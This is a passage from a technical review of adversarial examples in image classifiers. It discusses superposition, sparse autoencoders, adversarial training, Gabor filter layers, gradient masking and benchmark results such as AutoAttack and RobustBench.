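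The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. People can often work out which of a few labels a machine would give an image, and the evolved images do share some visible properties with the objects they are supposed to show. But guessing better than chance from a short list falls far short of recognizing the object. The network gave one of 1,000 possible labels nearly all of the probability.

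### Do faint perturbations affect people too?

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed and colleagues (2018) tested whether perturbing photographs of real objects shifts people's answers in the same direction as a network's. They computed perturbations that fooled ten networks at once, then showed viewers each picture for less than a tenth of a second, followed by a scrambled pattern that cuts visual processing short. Viewers chose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

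Viewers made more errors with the perturbation than with the same perturbation turned upside down, which is equally strong but no longer lines up with the picture. When the picture belonged to neither class, the perturbation made viewers more likely to choose the class it was made for. The changes, of up to 32 brightness levels, were large for this field, and people could see them given time. Some also blurred or strengthened visible edges, so part of the effect may come from ordinary editing of the picture.

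Veerabadran and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit and made the changes much smaller. They perturbed one copy of a photograph towards, for example, "cat" and another towards "truck". Viewers looked at both copies for as long as they liked, then chose the more cat-like one. The question must have seemed absurd to most people, because both copies looked like the original photograph, which showed neither a cat nor a truck. Yet they chose the copy perturbed towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 brightness levels.

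The effect is small and appears only across many answers from many people. The same perturbations routinely change a network's label, but nobody in the experiment mistook the photograph for a cat. Still, the effect rules out the simplest version of the claim that these patterns mean nothing to people. Human vision is slightly sensitive to at least some of them, though far less than a network is.

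In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather and colleagues (2023) generated metamers for neural networks and asked people to sort them into 16 categories. A metamer is an image that differs from another but looks the same to a given observer. To make one for a network, they started from noise and adjusted it until its activations in a chosen layer matched those of a natural photograph, much as Ilyas and colleagues had done to build their training sets. From that layer on, the network responds to both images in the same way.

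Metamers made from early layers were often easy to recognise, while those made from late layers were often completely unrecognisable, whether or not the network was trained with labels. This test is stricter than asking people to guess a machine's answer, because the volunteers had to name what they saw, and the network's internal response to each metamer was close to its response to a real photograph. Other networks tended to fail on the same metamers that people did. Much of what those images contain therefore seems to be specific to the network that produced them, rather than a pattern in the data that every network learns and only people overlook.

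## Interference between features that share dimensions

Faint patterns in the data are one explanation of why small changes have large effects. Another is that features interfere with each other. If a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, the features have to share those dimensions, so an attacker can change one feature by changing many others.

### How features come to overlap

Take a layer with m channels. At one position in the image, its activations are a list of m numbers, h. Many researchers assume that the layer represents each feature as a direction in this m-dimensional space, so that

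$$h=\sum_i a_i v_i .$$

Here vᵢ is the direction for feature i, with length 1, and aᵢ is how strongly the feature is present. A later layer can read out feature j by taking the inner product with vⱼ:

$$v_j\cdot h=a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,(v_i\cdot v_j).$$

The first term is the value it needs. The sum is interference from every other active feature whose direction overlaps with vⱼ. Directions at right angles don't overlap, but m dimensions have room for only m directions at right angles to one another. If there are more than m features, some must overlap. This arrangement is called superposition. Other researchers had already speculated that networks use it. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it in small trained networks and linked it to adversarial examples.

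Some overlap is unavoidable. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives a lower bound: for d directions in m dimensions, the squared overlaps add up to at least d(d − m)/m, counting each pair twice. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, the sum is at least 400 across 9,900 terms, so a typical overlap is at least about 0.2.

Networks can tolerate interference between features because most features are absent from most images. Suppose three features share a plane, with their directions 120 degrees apart, so each pair has an overlap of −0.5. If only the first is active, with a strength of 1, the readouts are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a rectifier turns them into 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If all three are equally active, they cancel out and every readout is 0, as if no feature were present. The network does well as long as such combinations are rare.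 Adding a negative constant b before the rectifier removes small positive interference.

An attacker can create combinations of features that rarely occur in ordinary images. Suppose 100 unrelated features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1. On an ordinary image, two of them might be fully active, which adds 0.2 to the target's readout, and a constant of −0.2 cancels that. If an attacker raises all 100 features by 0.05, each adds only 0.005, but together they add 0.5, half of what the target feature would produce at full strength. If the 100 changes had random signs, their total would typically be about 0.05. The same arithmetic applies to a filter and matched noise, with pixels in place of features.

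How much the overlap helps the attacker depends on how the changes are limited. If no feature may change by more than 0.05, changing the target feature alone raises its readout by 0.05, and changing all 101 features raises it by 0.55. The overlap helps much less under an l-2 limit. With a limit of 0.5, which is the l-2 length of a hundred changes of 0.05, changing the target feature alone raises its readout by 0.5, and the best mixture of changes raises it by 0.71. Both calculations assume that the attacker can set every feature separately, which is true in the toy models below but not in a photograph, where one pixel affects many features.

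### Toy models that copy their input

The network that Elhage and colleagues studied receives a list of feature values x, most of them zero, squeezes it into fewer dimensions and tries to reconstruct it:

$$x'=\operatorname{ReLU}(W^\top W x+b).$$

Each column of W is the direction of one feature, so WᵀW contains all the overlaps between features. Without superposition, its row for the first feature is (1, 0, 0, 0, …). With superposition, the row might be (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), and each ε lets an attacker influence that feature through another one. Elhage and colleagues controlled the amount of superposition by making the features rarer, since these networks represent more features when fewer are active at once. They attacked the networks with input changes a tenth as long as the average input. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features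 per dimension. They hesitated to extend this result to real networks because there are good explanations of adversarial examples that do not involve superposition.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis ran the experiment in both directions, with 100 features in 20 dimensions. First they trained 30 networks on data in which each feature was present in from 100% to 10% of the inputs. Networks with more superposition were again more vulnerable, this time to an attack that follows the gradient. The one exception was a dip in vulnerability where the features formed pairs that point in opposite directions. Each feature then overlaps with only one other, which may explain the dip, since the attacker can't combine interference from many features.

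This intervention changes the data as well as the superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that rarer features should, if anything, make the networks harder to attack, because more of the rectifiers are switched off. Their second intervention keeps the data the same and adds adversarial training, which lowered the number of features per dimension. In one pair of networks, features overlapped about twice as much on average in the ordinary network as in the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their remaining superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the directions seems to matter as well as their number. Elhage and colleagues had also tried adversarial training, and needed attack vectors 80% as long as the input vector to remove superposition completely.

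### Attacks on overlapping classes

Copying an input is a long way from classifying it. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built a classification task in which each input value counts as evidence for one class, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence in total. A linear layer E compresses the input x into m dimensions, and the score for class c is then w_c · Ex, where w_c is the direction for that class. If a perturbation δ is added, the lead of the target class t over the source class s grows by (w_t − w_s) · Eδ. For a given l-2 length ε, the growth is largest when δ is parallel to the vector it multiplies:

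$$\delta^\star=\varepsilon\,\frac{E^\top(w_t-w_s)}{\|E^\top(w_t-w_s)\|_2}.$$

Projected gradient descent found nearly the same perturbations as the formula. Their cosine similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 in 10 and 0.92 for 90 in 30, compared with 0.00 for random directions. This agreement is only weak evidence that superposition causes the vulnerability, because the formula is the gradient of the lead in a linear network, and a gradient attack should find it whether or not the classes overlap. Shi and colleagues likewise note that the formula alone does not establish superposition as the cause.

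Superposition affects which inputs the attack changes. In these networks, the evidence for a class enters along nearly the same direction the network uses to read it out. The attack therefore changes the evidence for a third class c in proportion to w_c · (w_t − w_s), where w_s and w_t are the source and target directions. Two networks can each have three classes in two dimensions and still call for different attacks. Suppose the source and target directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1) in both. If the third direction is (1, 1)/√2, its dot product with the difference (−1, 1) is 0, so the attack doesn't change the evidence for the third class. If the third direction is (1, −1)/√2 instead, the dot product is −√2, so the attack lowers the evidence for the third class to turn the source class into the target.

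The same reasoning predicts when attacks transfer between networks. Rotating all the directions in a network together changes none of the overlaps, so two networks that differ only by a rotation have identical best attacks. Stevinson and colleagues varied how similar the networks' arrangements of directions were by changing which inputs tended to be active together. When inputs were independent, separately trained networks learned different arrangements and only 5% of attacks transferred. When each class's inputs were paired with another's, 33% transferred. When the classes formed a ring in which neighbours were often active together, nearly all the networks learned the same arrangement and 98% of attacks transferred.

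Giving a network as many dimensions as classes removed the superposition. The directions became orthogonal, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. An attack counted as successful only if it changed the network's answer but not the correct answer, which was recalculated from the perturbed input. In networks with two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% with one class per dimension to 11.1% with four classes per dimension. Adding classes also gives the network more possible wrong answers, but the trend was similar with five dimensions.

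### From toy classes to photographs

Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer just before the class scores in image classifiers, most of them vision transformers. For each successful attack, they measured how the perturbation changed the score of every class, and compared these changes with those predicted from the overlaps between class directions. They left out the source and target classes because including them would have raised the correlation automatically. The table gives results for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, with an l-infinity limit of 2/255.

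| Width of the narrow layer | Average overlap of class directions | Correlation with predicted pushes | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

As the theory predicts, the correlation falls when the classes have more dimensions to share, from 0.61 to 0.34 on CIFAR-100. A ResNet-50, which is convolutional, shows the same trend on CIFAR-10, from 0.80 to 0.33. A wide layer can also behave like a narrow one. When Stevinson and colleagues trained a transformer without the extra layer but with a stronger penalty on large weights, its activations varied in about 6 directions instead of 29, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

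The last column is harder to reconcile with the idea that these overlaps are central. With ten dimensions for ten classes, the overlaps are small and barely predict what the attack does, yet the network is just as easy to fool. Stevinson and colleagues reasonably use the flat column to argue that vulnerability is not a side effect of lost capacity, since accuracy on blurred and noisy images does fall along with clean accuracy. But if overlapping class directions were the main weakness, adding dimensions should have made the network more robust. The high correlation at width 2 also partly reflects geometry, because two numbers then determine all ten scores and no attack can change one score without changing others.

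None of this contradicts their conclusion that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, and they state that they have not shown it to be necessary. An attack uses whichever weakness needs the smallest change to the input. They expect superposition to be the main weakness where capacity is tight and perhaps a secondary one elsewhere. Features could also still overlap in the hidden layers of the wide networks, but this experiment did not measure that.

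### Sparse autoencoders as a measuring tool

The directions of the classes can be read from the last layer's weights, but nobody has a list of the features in a hidden layer. Researchers estimate them with a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a few parts at a time. It has many more units than the layer has channels, and computes

$$z=\operatorname{ReLU}(Uh+b),\qquad \hat h=\sum_i z_i d_i .$$

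Researchers treat each learned direction dᵢ as a candidate feature. Training makes ĥ close to h while keeping most of the zᵢ at zero, either by applying a penalty or by allowing only a fixed number to be active.

Gorton and Lewis trained such autoencoders on ImageNet networks that had undergone adversarial training with l-2 limits of 0, 1, 3 or 5. With the same number of active units, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. They take this as a sign of less superposition, because a layer that represents more features should be harder to describe with only a few.

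The paper calls its network ResNet18 but lists stage widths of 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 channels. Those are the widths of a ResNet-50. A standard ResNet-18 has widths of 64, 128, 256 and 512, so either the name or the list must be wrong. The comparison between robust and ordinary networks may still hold, but anyone who wants to repeat it needs to know which network it used.

Reconstruction error is only a proxy for superposition. If all of a layer's activations lay close to a plane, an autoencoder could rebuild them from a few parts whether or not the features overlapped. Gorton and Lewis write that they know of no change other than reduced superposition that would lower the error, but activations moving closer to a plane could also lower it. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) found that adversarial training of the language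 model GPT-2 Small lowered the error by 2.65% and also concentrated the activations' variation in fewer directions, which could explain the lower error.

Gorton and Lewis also counted how many of the autoencoder's units were active. In the last stage, clean images activated 126 on average, images attacked with a single gradient step 128, and images attacked with projected gradient descent 351. In the first convolutional layer, the single-step attack activated the most units, with 46, compared with 40 for projected gradient descent and 36 for clean images. The large rise in the last stage could mean that the attack recruits many overlapping features, or that the autoencoder, trained on ordinary activations, needed many units to approximate unfamiliar ones. They do not report counts for random noise of equal size, which would have been a useful comparison. Stevinson and colleagues offer some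 reassurance from a different network, a vision transformer. When they replaced its activations for attacked images with an autoencoder's reconstruction, at least 89% of the images were still misclassified, so the reconstruction kept most of what made the attack work.

A different way of counting gives a different answer about adversarial training. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, take each autoencoder unit's share pᵢ of the total activity and compute the number of "effective features",

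$$F=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big).$$

Four equally active units give F = 4. If one unit has 97% of the activity and the others 1% each, F is about 1.2. Under this definition, superposition means that F exceeds the number of channels. In toy models where the true value is known, the estimate had a correlation of 0.94 with it.

Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training can raise the number of effective features, F, as well as lower it. F grew up to twofold when there were two classes to separate and fell by up to 60% when there were ten. Larger networks tended to gain effective features and smaller ones to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of theirs and the deep layers gained up to four times as many. They conclude that robustness does not always come from less superposition.

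This conflicts less directly with Gorton and Lewis's result than it seems to. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, and Bereska and colleagues would expect a network to lose features on a harder task like this. F also measures how evenly the activity is spread, so it can rise without any change in the overlaps. A fourfold rise does not amount to superposition if F started far below the number of channels. Their results do rule out using the number of features alone to predict how robust a network is.

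### What this adds for convolutional filters

Superposition adds little to the explanation of how the first layer responds to structured noise. A filter's response to stripes can be worked out directly from its weights, without knowing which features the layer represents. A first layer also doesn't always have to compress the image into fewer numbers, and ResNet-20's does not.

Interference could matter more in deeper layers. Stripes raise the output of many edge channels at every position. If the direction for a deeper feature, such as fur, overlaps slightly with many of the directions that the stripes activate, the small contributions add up and the network detects fur where there is none. This would be consistent with a pattern that has no target class and produces scattered labels.

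Interference is hard to tell from ordinary detection. A filter that detects fur should respond to fine edges, because fur consists of them. Its response to stripes is interference only if it comes from features unrelated to fur, and determining that requires a reliable list of features. The experiments above did not use stripes or waves, and their clearest results concern the final class directions. The closest evidence on early filters comes from Bereska and colleagues, who measured a loss of effective features there. They suggest that attackers can easily exploit layers that process simple image statistics, but they did not test this.

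An experimenter could test the idea on stripes by estimating the feature directions in a middle layer, adding stripes and random noise of equal size to the same photographs, and calculating how much of each readout comes from overlap. The experimenter could then subtract that part and check whether the correct label returns, which would show whether the overlap causes the errors.

### How the predictions differ

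In the account based on superposition, the weakness comes from how a network arranges its features, rather than from the data, as in the account based on non-robust features. A feature that is fragile in one network could therefore be robust in another that represents it along its own direction.

| Question | Non-robust features | Superposition |
|---|---|---|
| What happens if the layers get wider but the data stay the same? | The network stays vulnerable, because the patterns still predict labels | The network becomes more robust, unless it fills the space with more features |
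| What happens if the data contain no fragile patterns? | The network becomes more robust | A narrow network stays vulnerable |
| What does a perturbation change? | Patterns that predict the target class | Many features that overlap with the target, including unrelated ones |
| When does it transfer? | When both networks learned the same patterns | When both networks have similar overlaps |

Each mechanism can work without the other. The invented ears-and-texture classifier in the previous section had two features that didn't overlap, but a small shift still fooled it. In Stevinson and colleagues' task, all inputs are equally strong signs of their classes, and attacks succeeded only when the network was too narrow. For a real network, the question is how much each mechanism contributes.

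Existing results on photographs do not settle this. A network trained on perturbed images with wrong labels learns to classify ordinary photographs, which seems to favour patterns in the data as the explanation. Gorton and Lewis reply that the perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features. For this to explain the result, the features that overlap with "cat" in the network used to make the perturbations must also be more common in pictures of cats. This is possible, since Elhage and colleagues found that toy networks place features that occur together side by side when they cannot put them at right angles. Superposition could also explain why Nakkiran's perturbations fool one network but teach another nothing, if the two networks arrange their features differently. Since superposition can explain both results, neither is much evidence for it.

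As of 2026, the closest thing to a joint test of the two accounts is *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026), which connects them instead of separating them. Elimadi used the toy network with 100 features in 20 dimensions, but multiplied 30 features by 6 and the other 70, which stood for non-robust features, by 0.2. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly those 70 at all four levels of sparsity, including two at which ordinary training kept every feature. Elimadi concludes that adversarial training reduces superposition by removing non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to pack in.

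The set-up makes this clear result hard to avoid. The allowed perturbation was a tenth as long as the average input, and the strong features account for nearly all of the input's length. When a fifth of the features are active, the perturbation is about 1.3 long, while an active weak feature has a value of about 0.18. The attack can therefore swamp any weak feature, and dropping one adds little to the loss, which is the squared error of the reconstruction. There are also no labels for the features to predict, so "non-robust" here means small.

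To separate the two accounts, an experiment would have to vary fragility and overlap independently, for example by giving some weak but predictive features their own dimensions and making strong ones share. Attacks that mainly exploited the weak features would favour the explanation based on data, while attacks that mainly exploited those that share dimensions would favour superposition.

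## What changes in networks made to resist perturbations

If a network's filters cause its sensitivity to faint patterns, changing the filters should reduce that sensitivity. Adversarial training lets every layer adapt to attacks, which changes the filters indirectly. Some designs instead constrain the first filters to a chosen shape.

### What adversarial training penalises

When the limit ε is small, the worst-case loss that adversarial training lowers is approximately

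$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_xL(x)\|_1 .$$

The last term is the bound for a single filter, with the gradient in place of the weights. The training therefore penalises the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, and the penalty is largest for features that need large weights. In the invented classifier with weights of 4 for ears and 200 for a faint texture, nearly all of the penalty would fall on the texture. At larger perturbation limits, the approximation fails because the loss is no longer close to linear, so the training needs an attack with several steps.

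### Three filters for handwritten digits

Mądry and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits with a limit of 0.3, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Of the 32 filters in its first layer, the network used only three, and each of those had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter ignores neighbouring pixels. Together with its constant and the rectifier, it computes

$$\operatorname{ReLU}(\alpha x-\beta),$$

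which is a threshold. With α at 1 and β at 0.5, an attacker can raise a black background pixel to 0.3 and the output is still 0. A white pixel lowered to 0.7 gives 0.2 instead of 0.5, so the stroke gets fainter but does not disappear.

A filter with only one nonzero weight also removes the advantage of structured noise. Its l-1 and l-2 norms are equal, so matched noise moves its output no further than random noise of the same size. Its gain is the same at every frequency.

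Mądry and colleagues then built these features into a network by hand and trained it without adversarial examples. Projected gradient descent fooled it on every test image. The thresholds may well be necessary for this network's robustness, but they are not enough, because the later layers can still be sensitive to perturbations that get through. Thresholding also suits digits unusually well, since most of their pixels are nearly black or nearly white. A photograph has pixels at every brightness, so some will always lie close to the threshold.

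### Filters in larger robust networks

*Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2022) compares the 3 by 3 filters of 71 publicly available robust networks, more than 600 million filters in all, with those of ordinarily trained networks of the same 13 designs.

Almost all of the robust networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 had many first-layer filters that compute a weighted sum of a single pixel's three colours. Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that these filters also act as thresholds. They show feature maps from one network in which the perturbation has vanished from parts of the picture, such as the cat or the background. The maps illustrate this idea but don't measure how much the filters contribute to robustness. Using fewer weights should help, though, because matched noise can move the output of a filter with three non-zero weights at most √3,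 or 1.7, times as far as random noise does, compared with 5.2 times for a filter that uses all 27.

The deepest layers changed in the opposite direction. Ordinary networks had many similar filters there, mostly resembling a slight blur, while robust networks had more varied and complex filters. Across all layers, a single basic pattern accounted for 67% of the variation among ordinary filters, while the variation among robust filters was spread more evenly across patterns.

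These differences shrink on harder data. Gavrikov and Keuper measured a divergence of 0.55 on CIFAR-10, 0.16 on CIFAR-100 and 0.01 on ImageNet, on a scale where identical collections of filters score 0. The ImageNet result is only weak evidence that robust networks there need no special filters, because the robust networks in the sample averaged just 30.8% accuracy under attack and the comparison left out their first layers, which use larger filters. The result does show that varied filters are not enough for robustness, since ordinary ImageNet networks already have them and have almost no robustness.

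### Gradients and feature visualisations

An ordinary network's loss gradient with respect to the input pixels looks like static when displayed as an image. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues reported in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019) that in adversarially trained networks the gradient follows the outlines and other visible parts of the object. Large perturbations designed to fool such a network also tend to make the image look like the wrong class, which rarely happens with an ordinary network.

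*Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019), by Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, extended this to hidden units. Feature visualisation starts from noise or a photograph and changes the pixels to raise the output of one unit. With an ordinary network, this usually produces a fine texture that means little to a viewer, unless one adds rules that favour smooth images. Robust networks produced recognisable patterns without such rules.

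Both findings fit the penalty on gradients, which discourages networks from depending on faint detail. They raised some hope that robust networks respond to roughly what people see, but later work has been less encouraging. In the metamer experiments by Feather and colleagues, adversarial training made the images easier for people to recognise, but a gap between people and networks remained. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on a study of ImageNet classifiers, including modern convolutional networks and transformers, trained to resist changes of 4/255.

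### Fixing the shape of the first filters

A network can also get its first filters from a formula. In *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness*, Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2019) replaced up to three of the first layers with Gabor layers, in which every filter is a fading wave, repeated in evenly spaced directions. Training still adjusts each filter's wavelength, width, elongation, phase and overall strength, but not its basic form. The table gives the networks' accuracy when attacked with 200 steps of projected gradient descent from ten random starting points.

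| Images | Network | Limit | Ordinary | Gabor layers | Gabor layers with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 8/255 | 23.6% | 30.1% | 30.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-16 | 8/255 | 18.5% | 25.8% | 26.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet | 2/255 | 4.5% | 8.1% | 9.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | AlexNet | 2/255 | 15.1% | 14.8% | 14.7% |
| Handwritten digits | LeNet | 0.2 | 4.4% | 7.9% | 22.7% |
| ImageNet | VGG-16 | 8/255 | 3.0% | 2.2% | not tested |

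The gains are mostly modest, and on ImageNet there is none. Accuracy on clean images fell by at most about 3 percentage points.

Gabor filters could protect networks even though Gabor noise disturbs them, because a filter's shape and its gain are separate properties. The shape determines which pattern the filter responds to most strongly, and the gain determines how much it amplifies that pattern. Matched stripes of 10 brightness levels changed the output of the vertical-edge filter by 60. If we multiply all its weights by 0.2, it still responds most strongly to the same stripes, but they change its output by only 12. A Gabor-shaped filter with a small gain can therefore respond less to Gabor noise than an irregular filter with a large one.

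Pérez and colleagues found that the Gabor filters tended to have smaller gains than the ones they replaced. They reduced the gains further with a penalty on the filters' Lipschitz constant, which is the largest factor by which a filter can lengthen a perturbation. For a convolution that treats opposite edges of the image as joined, this constant equals the largest gain at any frequency. They derived a bound on it that falls as the Gaussian gets narrower, so the penalty favors narrow filters. On handwritten digits, every filter shrank to a single point, and the largest gain fell by a factor of almost five. Adversarial training had also produced single-point filters on digits, without using a formula.

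A small gain, like a small norm, is weak evidence of robustness because the freely learned weights after the Gabor filters can amplify the signal again. Pérez and colleagues did not measure how strongly the filters respond to noise compared with useful detail, or attack the networks with Gabor noise.

In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness to Image Perturbations* (2020), Dapello, Marques and colleagues gave ImageNet networks a front end modeled on the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. It has a fixed set of Gabor filters with settings drawn from recordings in primates, followed by simple models of two cell types and random noise like that of real neurons. Networks with this front end resisted small white-box perturbations better than the same networks without it, but were moderately less accurate on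 clean images. The noise and the cell models also contribute, so the shape of the filters can't be credited with the whole improvement.

### Masked gradients

A network can look robust because an attack fails to find perturbations that would fool it. If a network first rounds every pixel to one of a few levels, a tiny change to a pixel almost always has no effect. The gradient is then zero and gives the attack no direction to follow, which is called gradient masking. A somewhat larger change can still push pixels to another level and alter the answer. Random noise inside a network also makes attacks harder, because the gradient is different on every run and the attacker has to average over many runs.

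One-step adversarial training can unintentionally mask gradients. Mądry and colleagues trained a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 using one-step attacks with a limit of 8/255. Its accuracy was 90.3% on clean images and 95.1% under the one-step attack, but 0.0% under seven steps of projected gradient descent. The one-step attack produces a narrow range of perturbations, which the network can learn to recognise. The same design trained with projected gradient descent scored 56.1% under one step and 50.0% under seven.

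*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats a large drop in accuracy under a stronger attack as a warning sign, because a truly robust network should lose little. The results for Gabor layers contain several similar warning signs. With a limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the ordinary VGG-16 kept 23.6% accuracy, while Mądry and colleagues' ordinary wide ResNet kept 3.5%. On CIFAR-100, the ordinary AlexNet's accuracy rose from 4.8% to 5.4% when the limit doubled from 8/255 to 16/255, which a perfect attack could not produce because every perturbation within the smaller limit is also within the larger one. The VGG-16 with Gabor layers and the penalty scored 26.6% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training but only 19.4% with it. The attack probably failed to find perturbations that would have fooled some of these networks, so part of the reported gain may be false.

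AutoAttack, the standard test since 2020, reduces this risk by running four attacks and counting an image as correct only if the network still classifies it correctly after each one. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size. FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and Square changes random square regions without using gradients. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that Croce and Hein applied the test to more than 50 defended networks when they introduced it, and found many of them over 10 points less robust than their developers had reported.

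*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) shows the value of combining attacks. A face-recognition network with a privacy defence kept 88.8% accuracy under Square, 16.9% under FAB and 0.9% under each of the two versions of Auto-PGD. It classified no image correctly under all four attacks. Square, which does not use gradients, was the weakest attack here, so it would not have been a safe check on its own.

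### Robustness to one kind of noise

Even genuine robustness applies only to particular perturbations. An l-infinity limit of 4/255 allows small changes everywhere in an image. If changing one color value from its minimum to its maximum counts as 1, these changes can add up to about 2,360 on an image of 224 by 224 pixels. An l-1 limit of 75 allows a much smaller total, but the attacker can use it all to turn 25 pixels from black to white, and thresholds that remove faint changes don't stop this.

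*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared networks trained only against l-infinity attacks. One large convolutional network was 57.7% accurate under l-infinity attacks with a limit of 4/255, 47.0% under l-2 attacks with a limit of 2, and 22.2% under l-1 attacks with a limit of 75. The paper's own largest network reached 71.0%, 70.4% and 46.7%, so robustness carried over to the other attack types better at that scale, but still incompletely. A benchmark described in *Auto-ART* tested 16 networks with nine attacks at 20 strengths each. In the worst case over all of these, accuracy fell below random guessing, although that result depends on how strong the strongest attacks were.

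The same holds for frequency, since the random-noise training that Yin and colleagues tested protected networks against fine waves but not against the coarsest.

The size limit is the main problem in protecting these networks against stripes and swirls. If no perturbation within 4/255 changes a network's answer on an image, no stripes that faint can change it. But most studies of structured noise use larger limits, from 10/255 to 16/255. Mądry and colleagues' network for digits lost its accuracy abruptly when perturbations went just beyond the limit used in its training. In Co and colleagues' study, a single Perlin pattern at 16/255 more than doubled the error rate of the adversarially trained network.

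### The best results so far

RobustBench is a public ranking of defended networks under AutoAttack. Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026) surveyed all 186 adversarially trained networks in the ranking in July 2026. The newest dated from 2024, so the table adds two strong results from outside the ranking, one by Wang and colleagues and one from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025).

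| Images and limit | Network | Type | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 with MeanSparse | Convolutional | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ViT-L/2 | Transformer | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L with MeanSparse | Transformer | 78.80% | 62.12% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 83.9% | 71.0% |

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 network classified 45.8% of perturbed images correctly, under a weaker test than those used now. Classifiers have improved a lot since then, but the best still get a quarter or more of the images wrong under changes that a person would hardly notice.

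Two of these results use *MeanSparse* (2024), which takes an adversarially trained network and suppresses small variations of each channel around its average. A perturbation that moves a channel only slightly then has no effect on the next layer. Flat steps of this kind can also mask gradients, so it is important that the test behind the table's figures includes an attack that doesn't use gradients.

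Networks trained to resist perturbations are less accurate on clean images. Bunzel found that their accuracy was lower than that of ordinary networks of the same or a similar design by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The best robust ImageNet network in the ranking is 12.2 points below the best ordinary one, but that gap reflects differences in size and design as well as training. The loss is not limited to convolutional networks, since *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) estimates that adversarial training lowers the accuracy of transformers by about 10 points.

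### Convolutional networks, transformers and CLIP

Without adversarial training, transformers are not much harder to fool than convolutional networks, as the results of Ortega Caro and colleagues and the attacks on transformers for tissue images showed. This suggests that convolution is not the main source of the weakness. CLIP is vulnerable too. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) describes universal perturbations that mislead many CLIP encoders, including ones the attacker did not use to compute the perturbations.

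Adversarial training allows a closer comparison of convolutional networks and transformers. Wang and colleagues list results from another group that trained ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional design, and Swin, a transformer, on the same number of images. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, the medium-sized ConvNeXt was 55.8% accurate and the medium-sized Swin 56.2%. The large versions reached 58.5% and 59.6%. In Wang and colleagues' own tests under projected gradient descent, ConvNeXt was 1.2 points more accurate than a standard vision transformer when both were trained on ImageNet alone. When larger versions were trained on a further 400 million captioned images, the transformer was ahead, with 62.2% to ConvNeXt's 58.5%.

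The amount of data has a larger effect than the choice between the two designs. Wu and colleagues trained a transformer on CIFAR-10, both alone and mixed with images from a diffusion model. Its accuracy under a projected gradient descent attack was 56.9% with only real images and 73.8% when nine tenths of the images were generated.

Adding convolution can even improve robustness. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) replaced the patch-cutting step of a vision transformer with a few small convolutional layers. Robustness rose, especially against kinds of perturbation not used in training.

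Convolution seems to account for little of the overall weakness to adversarial attacks. Under the same adversarial training, convolutional networks and transformers differ by a few percentage points in accuracy under attack, while the training itself raises that accuracy from almost zero to more than half. These comparisons use attacks fitted to each network and image, so they don't measure how much convolution contributes to the damage from ready-made stripes and waves. Its contribution there could be larger, as the earlier experiments on small networks suggest.

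## What an active filter says about the presence of a concept

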